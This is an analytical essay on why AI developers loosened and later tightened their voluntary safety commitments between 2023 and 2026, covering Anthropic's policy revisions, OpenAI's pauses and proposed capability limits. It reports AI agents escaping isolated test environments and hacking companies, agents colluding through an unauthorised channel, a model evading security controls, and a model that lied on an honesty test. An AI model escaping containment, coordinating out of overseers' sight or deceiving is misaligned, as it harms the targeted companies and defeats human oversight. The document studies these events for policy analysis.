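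Under step 3, several of these companies have taken on new duties. Anthropic now promises regular risk reports and a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. Meta added loss of control to the dangers it assesses. The institute recorded these additions and gave credit for some of them, but its reviewers did not think they made up for the lost promises. That judgement depends on how much a promise to pause was worth, and readers who doubt that any company would have kept one may disagree.

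One reviewer went further and said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The retreat may have made all such promises less credible, but it can't have caused all the changes in the table. OpenAI adopted its new wording in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's revision, and DeepMind's version 3.0 was in force by that December.

### How the institute's views might affect the result

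The Index partly reflects what the Future of Life Institute campaigns for. Two of its indicators are whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. If all the indicators in a domain counted equally, these two would make up a thirtieth of the overall score, so they can't explain most of the low grades.

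The choice of reviewers and the standard they applied probably matter more. The institute selected the panel for expertise and freedom from conflicts of interest. Several members are also well-known campaigners, including David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction, and Sneha Revanur, who founded a youth organisation that advocates AI regulation. In the existential safety domain, the institute asks for a detailed plan that is highly likely to keep superintelligent AI under control. Nobody has one, and the best grade was a D+. Without that domain, Anthropic would have scored about 2.9, a B−. Depending on how soon they expect superintelligence, readers could reasonably ignore the domain or consider it the most important of the six.

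Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises developers of open-weight models even though businesses that use these models can build in the safety controls they need. This is a fair objection to grades based on the assumption that the developer controls how people use a model, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

The institute's views have less influence on the table of changed wording, because anyone can check the table against the companies' documents. Those views could still affect which changes the institute emphasised. It organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it was likely to treat the loss of a promise to pause as more important than a new reporting duty.

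### What the White House study measured

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in August 2025, split the eight White House commitments into 30 parts, using the original wording. It gave each of the 16 companies that had signed a 1 for a part if the company's own public documents showed that it had met that part, and a 0 if they didn't. Press reports and leaks did not count.

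The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. On that measure, 11 of the 16 scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 67%.

These scores measure how much companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company that guards its model weights well has good reason not to describe its defences, because the description could help thieves. Some of the 11 companies that scored zero also build few models of their own, so they had less to protect. The zeros are therefore weak evidence that companies left their weights exposed.

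If a company can keep a promise only by acting publicly, a lack of public evidence is a stronger sign that it hasn't kept it. The companies had also agreed to encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses, for example by offering rewards. A reward scheme is unlikely to attract many reports if outsiders can't find it. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average score was 34%.

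The method could also be too generous. Fourteen companies scored 100% on marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can identify them, but many got that score because they made no models that produce either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, which is respectable for wording as vague as "advancing privacy" but leaves many scores open to dispute.

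The study can't show whether commitments weakened, because it scored what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, not changes in what they had promised. It also can't show that the promises had any effect. The study suggests that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they have done to meet it and whether they would have done the same without it.

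## The safety policies revised in 2025 and 2026, and the dispute over why

Developers' safety frameworks were designed from the start to account for careless rivals. METR developed the idea of these frameworks in 2023 with Holden Karnofsky's help, and proposed an escape clause in its first post about them. Under the clause, a cautious developer could keep building stronger models if its rivals' work was unacceptably dangerous and the developer had tried everything else, including campaigning for regulation. It would then have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky reproduces the clause in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his post on Anthropic's revision.

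In 2023, Anthropic's own exception to its promise to pause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. GovAI points out that the company widened the exception in October 2024, so that it could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. This wider exception had been in place for 16 months when Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026.

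Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a similar exception, which applies only while OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the careless rival's. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 10, and OpenAI and another developer with the same clause both scored 8. Neither could cite the other as a reason to cut back. But if a third developer released a dangerous model with safeguards that scored 2, both could drop to 3. OpenAI would also have to judge that the change did not increase the overall risk of severe harm, which may be easy to argue once a model with weaker safeguards is on sale.

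Google DeepMind also dropped its promise to put dangerous models on hold, according to the Future of Life Institute's interpretation. Meta replaced its promise to stop development with a promise to develop "with mitigations".

### Loosening a promise by interpretation

A developer can also keep its wording and read it generously. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks such cases, and Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes three of them:

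- In August 2025, xAI set a limit on dishonesty. It would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model meant for coding.
- In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Critics said this rating required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only if a model could also act on its own over long periods.
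- The same month, Google released an updated version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, up from 31.1% for the model it was supposedly running on. Google had promised new risk evaluations after any material increase in performance. It said the older evaluations still applied, and later added that it had run further safety tests.

The xAI case is the clearest because the limit was a number. Google may have tested its update properly without publishing the results. In all three cases, the company decided the question itself around the time of a launch, and no outside body could overrule it.

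### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's revision was the largest and best documented. The table compares its earlier commitments with those in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and draws partly on GovAI's analysis.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Do not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures | In other situations, Anthropic may continue with a model whose risks it considers unacceptable |
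| Theft of model weights | Protect more dangerous future models against state-backed thieves | Recommend this protection to the whole industry | Anthropic may train such models without it |
| AI that does AI research | Once a model can replace an entry-level researcher, make a case that its risks are under control | Set a single, higher threshold, at AI that doubles the pace of progress | A model between the two thresholds no longer requires that case |
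| Safeguards already in use | Maintain them | Maintain or improve them, whatever rivals do | No loosening |
| Reporting | Write reports on models' capabilities and safeguards | Publish a report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some models used only inside the company | A new duty |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two narrow situations. The first is when it is in the lead, which requires "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon build a comparable model. Anthropic is unlikely to have that evidence when the leading companies are a few months apart. The second requires strong evidence that every relevant competitor can show its own models are safe, so one careless company would release Anthropic from the promise.

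GovAI says Anthropic used to start from strict future safeguards that it could relax if rivals did not match them, and now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also stopped listing nuclear and radiological weapons among its catastrophic risks. It had been assessing cyber operations without making them a formal category, and it removed its reference to them five months before cyberattacks by AI agents became the year's most alarming incidents.

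If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing the danger from other companies' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must now both approve the risk report. This makes it harder for executives to use a rival's carelessness as an excuse unnoticed, but the board and the trust can still approve the report.

### Anthropic's reasons for the change

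Anthropic's original plan relied on other people becoming more concerned. When a model reached a danger threshold, the company would add safeguards and use its test results to persuade other developers and governments to act. Anthropic expected that no company could implement some of the later safeguards alone, but hoped that by then "the world would clearly see the dangers" and governments would help.

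The first part of the plan partly worked. To meet its own requirements, Anthropic built filters to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and other companies adopted similar ones. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick without something like the policy, but he is less sure the result was worth so much effort.

The thresholds persuaded fewer people than Anthropic had hoped, because the company often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models began passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that developers have released stronger models by the time they finish.

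In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky calls this gap a grey zone and expects it to last a long time. A company there would have to pause because it could not rule out a danger, but it would lack the evidence to convince anyone else that the danger was real. He thinks others would mostly see such a pause as crying wolf.

Anthropic's second reason was that one company's restraint achieves little. It argued that if Anthropic stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". Jared Kaplan made the same argument more briefly when he spoke of competitors "blazing ahead".

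The next level of safeguards would also have been very burdensome. Many people at Anthropic took the old policy to mean that future models would need protection against state-backed hackers, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of building such models within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to provide that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites research from RAND, a policy institute, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

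Karnofsky adds a reason Anthropic's announcement left out. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own rules would require a ruinous pause. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the dangerous abilities, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. His account shows the promise had some force, since he would not have felt this pressure if the company had expected to ignore the rule.

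Anthropic has replaced the fixed limits with published risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on. Karnofsky argues that people work harder towards a goal that is difficult but possible than towards one that nobody expects to reach. This has some early support. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early. The system was meant to match or beat the combined findings of the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such weaknesses.

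Anthropic chose that goal and judged the result itself. A roadmap can speed up safety work but can't stop a release, because the only consequence for the company of missing a goal is embarrassment. Karnofsky thinks embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews are still a strong incentive, though weaker than the threat of having to stop training.

### The critics and the replies

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Gallagher quotes them and summarises their argument that training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and that the investors and computing companies that supply the money and chips won't tolerate promises that reduce their returns. On this argument, even a developer that cares about safety has to behave much like one that only wants profit,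 or it will lose the resources it needs to stay at the frontier.

The prediction fits well with Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company kept while that was easy and dropped when its leaders could foresee having to honour it. It fits less well with the rest of the policy. The filters against weapons requests cost money and annoy customers when they block harmless questions, yet Anthropic has kept them and promised to go on doing so regardless of what its rivals do.

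An earlier change follows the predicted pattern more closely. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves that its security had to stop. The old rule excluded only employees working for highly sophisticated state attackers, while the new one excluded every sophisticated insider. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which contains a log of past changes, attributes the change to the small number of employees who could steal a model. The company saw a bigger danger in many users finding a way around its filters. That may be correct, but Anthropic relaxed the rule just before it had to meet it, as its stricter safeguards came into force the same month.

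Gallagher makes a separate criticism about the law. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, which holds large developers to their published frameworks. But just before the law took effect, the company published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. This framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so Anthropic could remove the pause promise from its voluntary policy weeks later without changing its legal duties.

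The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included both the compliance framework and the withdrawn promise in a list of actions he found hard to reconcile with Anthropic's image. Dario Amodei replied with his own list of costly choices, including strict biological filters, delaying the Mythos model and the clash with the Defense Department. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these choices came at substantial cost but suspects that other considerations left the company little choice in several of them. Amodei's examples are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety before money, but they don't answer the narrower complaint that it withdrew a promise other people had relied on.

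Karnofsky replies that people relied on the policy too much. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it, although he accepts that the company was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise. He doesn't believe any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a document like this, and he thinks that waiting until the last moment to say so would have sent other companies a worse signal than saying it early. But if he is right about what developers will do, Hermle and Leicht were right that voluntary promises are weak.

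GovAI's analysts were less troubled than others by the loss of the promise, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would keep it. They still think the change makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise would have caused more of a scandal than publishing a worrying report. They also suggest firm promises that Anthropic could easily have made, such as keeping a minimum number of staff working on the roadmap's goals. Anthropic didn't make such promises, which weakens the claim that the old policy's only fault was that its requirements were impossible to meet.

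### Later amendments and the first test

Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026:

- **Version 3.1 (2 April)** stated that Anthropic remained free to pause in situations the policy did not cover, and "would strongly consider" it. This made the company's position clearer without obliging it to do anything.
- **Version 3.2 (29 April)** gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers, which strengthened oversight.
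- **Version 3.3 (26 May)** changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model now has to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, where before it only had to help significantly. But the threshold now covers weapons about as deadly as Covid-19, where before it covered only far worse ones, so the change is stricter in one respect and looser in another.
- **Version 3.4 (8 July)** let Anthropic share its complete risk reports with as few as 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. It also required the company to disclose, in general terms, when it had removed material from the public version.

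The last version also redefined the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for the pace of progress to double, largely because of AI. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in an ordinary year, which together make AI development 9 times more effective. At double the pace, one year would bring two years of progress, an improvement of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Progress that holds steady does not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI.

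On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and did not claim that any current model had met the threshold. Five days earlier, METR had published an analysis of Anthropic's internal data, which found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

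METR also calculated that figures in Anthropic's unredacted August report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, just short of double. It thought the company might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic had rewritten the threshold only a week before that date. The company said it was fixing a definition that had proved hard to pin down, and the close result suggests that the wording mattered.

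Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to keep detailed records of its AI development, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, test its models' alignment and publish the findings for outside review. It requires a pause only if one of the two narrow situations applies. According to Karnofsky, the nearest equivalent threshold in the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause, slow down or invoke its escape clause. The comparison is imperfect because the old threshold applied to a particular model's capabilities, and Anthropic says its current models fall short. Still, the old promise might have begun to constrain Anthropic less than nine months after the company dropped it. The six-week training delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November was voluntary, and Amodei called it a proactive step, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

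### Competition or experience

Competition is the cause that developers mention most. OpenAI wrote it into its exception, Kaplan gave it as a reason, and Anthropic called it a collective action problem. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. But developers were already competing when they made their promises in 2023, so competition alone can't explain why the promises weakened when they did. Stronger models are a more likely explanation, because as models approached the danger thresholds, developers would soon have to give up a great deal to keep promises that had previously required no sacrifice.

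Competition can also tighten standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. His account needs support from elsewhere because he is describing his own company's influence, but rivals did copy Anthropic's framework and some of its filters. They are more likely to copy a practice that costs little. Anthropic itself promises to match better safeguards elsewhere only if it can do so at a similar or lower cost, and it does not promise to delay a model to catch up.

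Anthropic also says that it learned from experience, and the timing supports this. In October 2024, it reported that its latest round of tests had finished three days late, and it extended the allowed interval from three months to six because rushed tests were less useful. On 10 February 2026, it said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could replace an entry-level AI researcher. The major revision two weeks later removed that threshold.

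Anthropic's experience better explains why it wanted different rules than why the new ones were looser. A company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could treat it as dangerous, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it brought in stricter safeguards without being sure it needed them. It would not promise to do the same at the next level, where caution might have meant stopping for years. The uncertainty was similar in both cases, but the downside of caution was greater at the next level and depended largely on competition.

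### Pressure from the US government

The revision came out in the same month as Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department over the use of Claude for military purposes and mass surveillance, but the idea for it predates the dispute. Karnofsky had already been pushing for the change for about a year. The dispute could have affected the publication date, but Anthropic had no obvious reason to weaken this policy to placate the government, because the policy covers catastrophic risks from the models themselves and the dispute was over limits on what customers may do with Claude. A company trying to placate the department would have given way on surveillance or weapons, but Anthropic did not, and it lost its federal business.

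The government's wider attitude is a more plausible influence. Anthropic cited the political climate and said that discussion of safety had made little progress at the federal level. Karnofsky began pushing for the change within weeks of Trump's return to office, but he had also started working full-time at Anthropic that January, which would explain the timing just as well. OpenAI added its exception about three months after Trump took office. Trump's return can't explain Anthropic's larger exception, which the company adopted in October 2024, before he won the election and while Biden's executive order was still in force.

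### What is left of premise 4

Premise 4 is that commitments weakened because outside concern fell. If that means concern among the general public, the premise is wrong in Anthropic's case, because polls show public concern was steady or rising around February 2026. Neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky mentioned the public losing interest. The premise is slightly stronger for the exceptions of October 2024 and April 2025, when Gallup's measure of concern was below its 2023 level. But Pew's measure had barely moved, and the stated reason for both exceptions was rivals' conduct.

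A version of the premise about governments still partly holds. Karnofsky denies that worse prospects for regulation prompted the revision, but he also writes that the situation might be different if there were strong and broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power. He therefore accepts that official attention mattered, though in his account it had never been strong enough. Anthropic similarly wrote in its announcement that it had expected governments to become more involved as models grew more dangerous, and that they did not.

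This mechanism differs from the one in premise 3, where outside concern restrains a developer by threatening it with penalties. Anthropic wanted governments to restrain its rivals. A delay hurts a developer much less if its rivals have to wait too. If the government shows no interest in regulation, delaying hurts the developer more, even if the public is as worried as ever and would punish an accident just as severely.

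If weak official attention was an important cause, a firm promise should have become easier to restore when officials began paying attention again in the second half of 2026. Anthropic had not restored one by mid-November, when its policy still allowed it to continue past the research threshold. Amodei wrote at the end of that month that he hoped to formalise the company's new voluntary steps over time.

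## The pauses and delays of 2026, and what prompted them

Anthropic delayed training its next model nine months after dropping its promise to pause, although no rule required the delay. By then, OpenAI had paused training twice and shelved a model it had planned to release. If developers invest in safety partly because outsiders are worried (premise 2), outside concern should also help explain these decisions.

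### From the break-in to the shelved model

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had taken part in the break-in, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

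Other developers soon reported cases of their own, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 July, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. On 5 August, Meta blamed a misconfigured test for letting its Muse model reach the internet and hack another company. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but Google didn't say so until 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

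By 28 July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Reece (2026), a blogger, quoted its statement that industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time to address emerging risks". The signatories were asking for the means to slow down, a more modest request than the six-month pause campaigners wanted in 2023. Dario Amodei later used the letter's phrase in the titles of two essays.

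OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the pause to an unreleased model's escape and reported that the company had moved resources into safety. According to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, the pause lasted two weeks and applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The company also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman said OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a push to secure its systems. Within a week of restarting the large run, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

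In September, Sam Altman discussed with staff whether OpenAI could coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) mentions resignations, former researchers' warnings and the security incidents as the background. But it also reports that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power. Because of this shortage, OpenAI, like Anthropic, would have given up less by pausing training.

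OpenAI paused a second time later that month, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. This time the company stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but they gave no figure.

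On 28 September, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns that the company's researchers had raised, while Exame cites a report that the model had done worse than its predecessor in safety tests. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to something it had learned about its own model. The company signed the White House accord the next day, but the accord would not have prevented the release.

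### What Anthropic stopped and what it continued

Anthropic announced its first restrictions on 31 August. It had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, and for several weeks it had stopped using its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted every developer to act as though the break-in had been its own.

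The essay proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed to only one, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The company agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the access has since proved narrower than promised. He thinks developers are doing something useful by letting evaluators in, but are holding some things back to protect their intellectual property.

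On 30 November, Amodei described what else the company had done:

- It delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, when a model learns from a vast amount of data.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters for detecting misuse improve, and it held back the full internal use of one model.
- It began a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, nobody at Anthropic may use the model for research meant to make future models more capable.
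- It moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and began moving more than 100 others.
- It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the people moving include several of Anthropic's most senior capability researchers. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on computers with tightly restricted access.

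Anthropic continued its smaller AI research projects, and Amodei acknowledged in a note to the essay that they would make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

The 14-day wait delays Anthropic's research by less than two weeks, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would make them 10% faster, the work they do in 14 days with the old model would have taken 14 ÷ 1.1, or about 12.7 days, with the new one, so they lose about 1.3 days. They would lose seven days if the new model made them twice as fast. The rule would therefore matter most if AI came to do most of the research, which is the situation Amodei wants to keep from running out of control.

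Some readers doubted that the training delay was a sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages anyway. Another expected that an employee would expose the pause if it were a sham. Anthropic had delayed a model before without a safety motive. In late 2024, Amodei said that Opus 3.5, which Anthropic had planned for that year, would arrive "at some point". The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* linked that delay to the difficulty all the leading companies were having in making better models.

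The staff transfers are stronger evidence than the delay, because a company that was only waiting for its normal schedule to resume would have no reason to take senior researchers off capability work. METR might also be able to check the schedule, if its access is good enough.

### What the developers only proposed

Most of what Amodei and OpenAI's leaders wrote that autumn concerned rules that did not exist yet. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than the 14 days his company adopted. Global News interprets the difference as a sign of the pressure on developers to satisfy investors, though Amodei described the shorter period as an experiment that he might extend. His proposed law would also require developers to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would let officials block models that lacked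 adequate safeguards. He still opposed stopping AI development altogether, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable".

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" in an essay on 6 September, days after Astra's launch. He favoured voluntary slowdowns until developers had common safety standards, Exame reports. On 22 November he proposed a limit on capability that no developer would cross until researchers had better ways to monitor models. Researchers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and he expects such methods to become less reliable.

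A common limit needs a common measure, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gives the correct tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower log-perplexity means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over tokens, as is usual, its figures can be converted into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives the correct next token. The figures below come from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

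| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where OpenAI expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Small improvements in prediction therefore came with large gains in ability. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI doesn't know which abilities will come next, and that the measure has weaknesses. Developers use different data, and a model can become more capable by reasoning step by step without its perplexity changing, so a developer could respect the limit and still make its model more dangerous. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that outsiders can't verify these figures, because OpenAI measured them on its own private code.

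OpenAI published the figures rather than just suggesting it. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), this gave rivals a clearer idea of the company's progress, and METR confirmed that this had a real downside.

On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman endorsed the idea of limiting how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The limits they proposed could rise as safety techniques improve. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman admitted that this was "not a natural position" for him. Amodei's plan relies on law, while theirs relies on agreement among developers and leaves open who would check that developers stayed within the limits and what would happen to one that didn't. The Vanguard USA found no sign that any other developer had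 agreed to Pachocki's version.

### Signs that the industry did not slow down

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The site is hostile to Amodei's proposals and had an interest in contrasting Google with Anthropic, but releases are easy to check. Constantin reports that on 29 November, the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited Gemini's recent leap in ability to self-improvement. Google was therefore presenting self-improvement as an achievement, while Amodei wanted the law to slow it down.

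METR estimated that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had doubled in a year, and the researchers thought AI's own help was a large part of the reason, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A six-week delay doesn't cancel out that speedup. Even with no progress during those weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

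OpenAI's progress accelerated steeply in 2026 too. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that Pachocki attributes this mainly to earlier investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much further it would have got without the two pauses. The developers that paused progressed more slowly than they could have, but probably faster than in 2025.

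### Four episodes compared

If a single cause drives developers' safety decisions, it should account for both the years when they loosened their commitments and the months when they held models back. The table lists four episodes since ChatGPT's release.

| Episode | Public concern | Official attention | Incidents | Competition | What developers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Rose sharply | Rose sharply | None on the scale of 2026 | Strong, but models were far from the danger thresholds | Made voluntary commitments and published the first safety frameworks. None of the leading developers paused |
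| 2024 to 2025 | Roughly flat in Pew's polls, lower in Gallup's | Fell in Washington from January 2025, rose in the EU and California | Few public ones, but tests gave more cause for worry | Strong, with models nearing the thresholds | Anthropic and OpenAI widened their exceptions. Anthropic also delayed a model and added safeguards |
| January to June 2026 | High | Low in Washington until June | Some had happened, but the public did not know | Strong | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but restricted access to Mythos |
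| July to November 2026 | High, with little measurable change | Rose sharply | Several serious ones became public | Strong, and Google kept releasing models | OpenAI paused twice and shelved a model. Anthropic delayed training and releases |

Public concern doesn't explain the difference between the last two episodes. About as many Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly in October 2026 as in February, yet Anthropic loosened its policy in February and was holding models back by the autumn. People who had long been worried may have started to care more about the issue, which could have made their concern more politically important. No pollster asked about that regularly enough to tell.

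Official attention fits better, because it moved in the same direction as developers' promises in 2023, and again in the United States in 2025 and both halves of 2026. But Anthropic's conduct in February 2025 is a clear exception. Days before Anthropic was due to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its safety team warned that the model might help someone make a biological weapon. Amodei delayed the release for almost a week of tests, which found that the model was less capable than the team had feared. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on a Bloomberg report, says rivals were rushing out their own models and Anthropic was completing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. The US government had also just turned away from AI safety, so Anthropic had both political and commercial reasons to go ahead.

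That delay lasted only days, though, and it resulted from the company's 2023 safety framework. Concern outside the company that year may therefore have influenced the decision to delay, through a rule that remained after the concern had faded.

OpenAI's August pause is also hard to explain by official attention, because it came before the White House accord, the federal subpoenas and the Super Intelligence Force. But the Federal Trade Commission had opened its inquiry in the summer, and OpenAI could have expected a wider government response and been influenced by the prospect of regulation before anyone threatened it publicly.

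Incidents and alarming test results explain the delays of 2025 and 2026 more directly. OpenAI paused after its agents broke into Hugging Face and again after another model evaded its controls. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor safety results, and Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet because of a specific fear about what it could do. But incidents don't explain the promises of 2023, which developers made before their models had done anything comparable. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were worried about future systems when they argued that year, in *Governance of superintelligence*, that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop anyone from creating superintelligence, and that doing so might take a global surveillance regime.

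Leaders' worries can't have been enough by themselves either. In November 2025, OpenAI warned that superintelligence could be catastrophic and asked whether to slow AI development to study systems that could improve themselves (Das, 2025, *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*). OpenAI announced its first pause nine months later, after the break-in.

Competition helps explain why the delays were so short. Anthropic waited only six weeks, and it set a 14-day waiting period, though its chief executive thinks the period should last at least 60 days. But competition was strong in every episode, so it can't explain why developers loosened their safety practices in some and tightened them in others.

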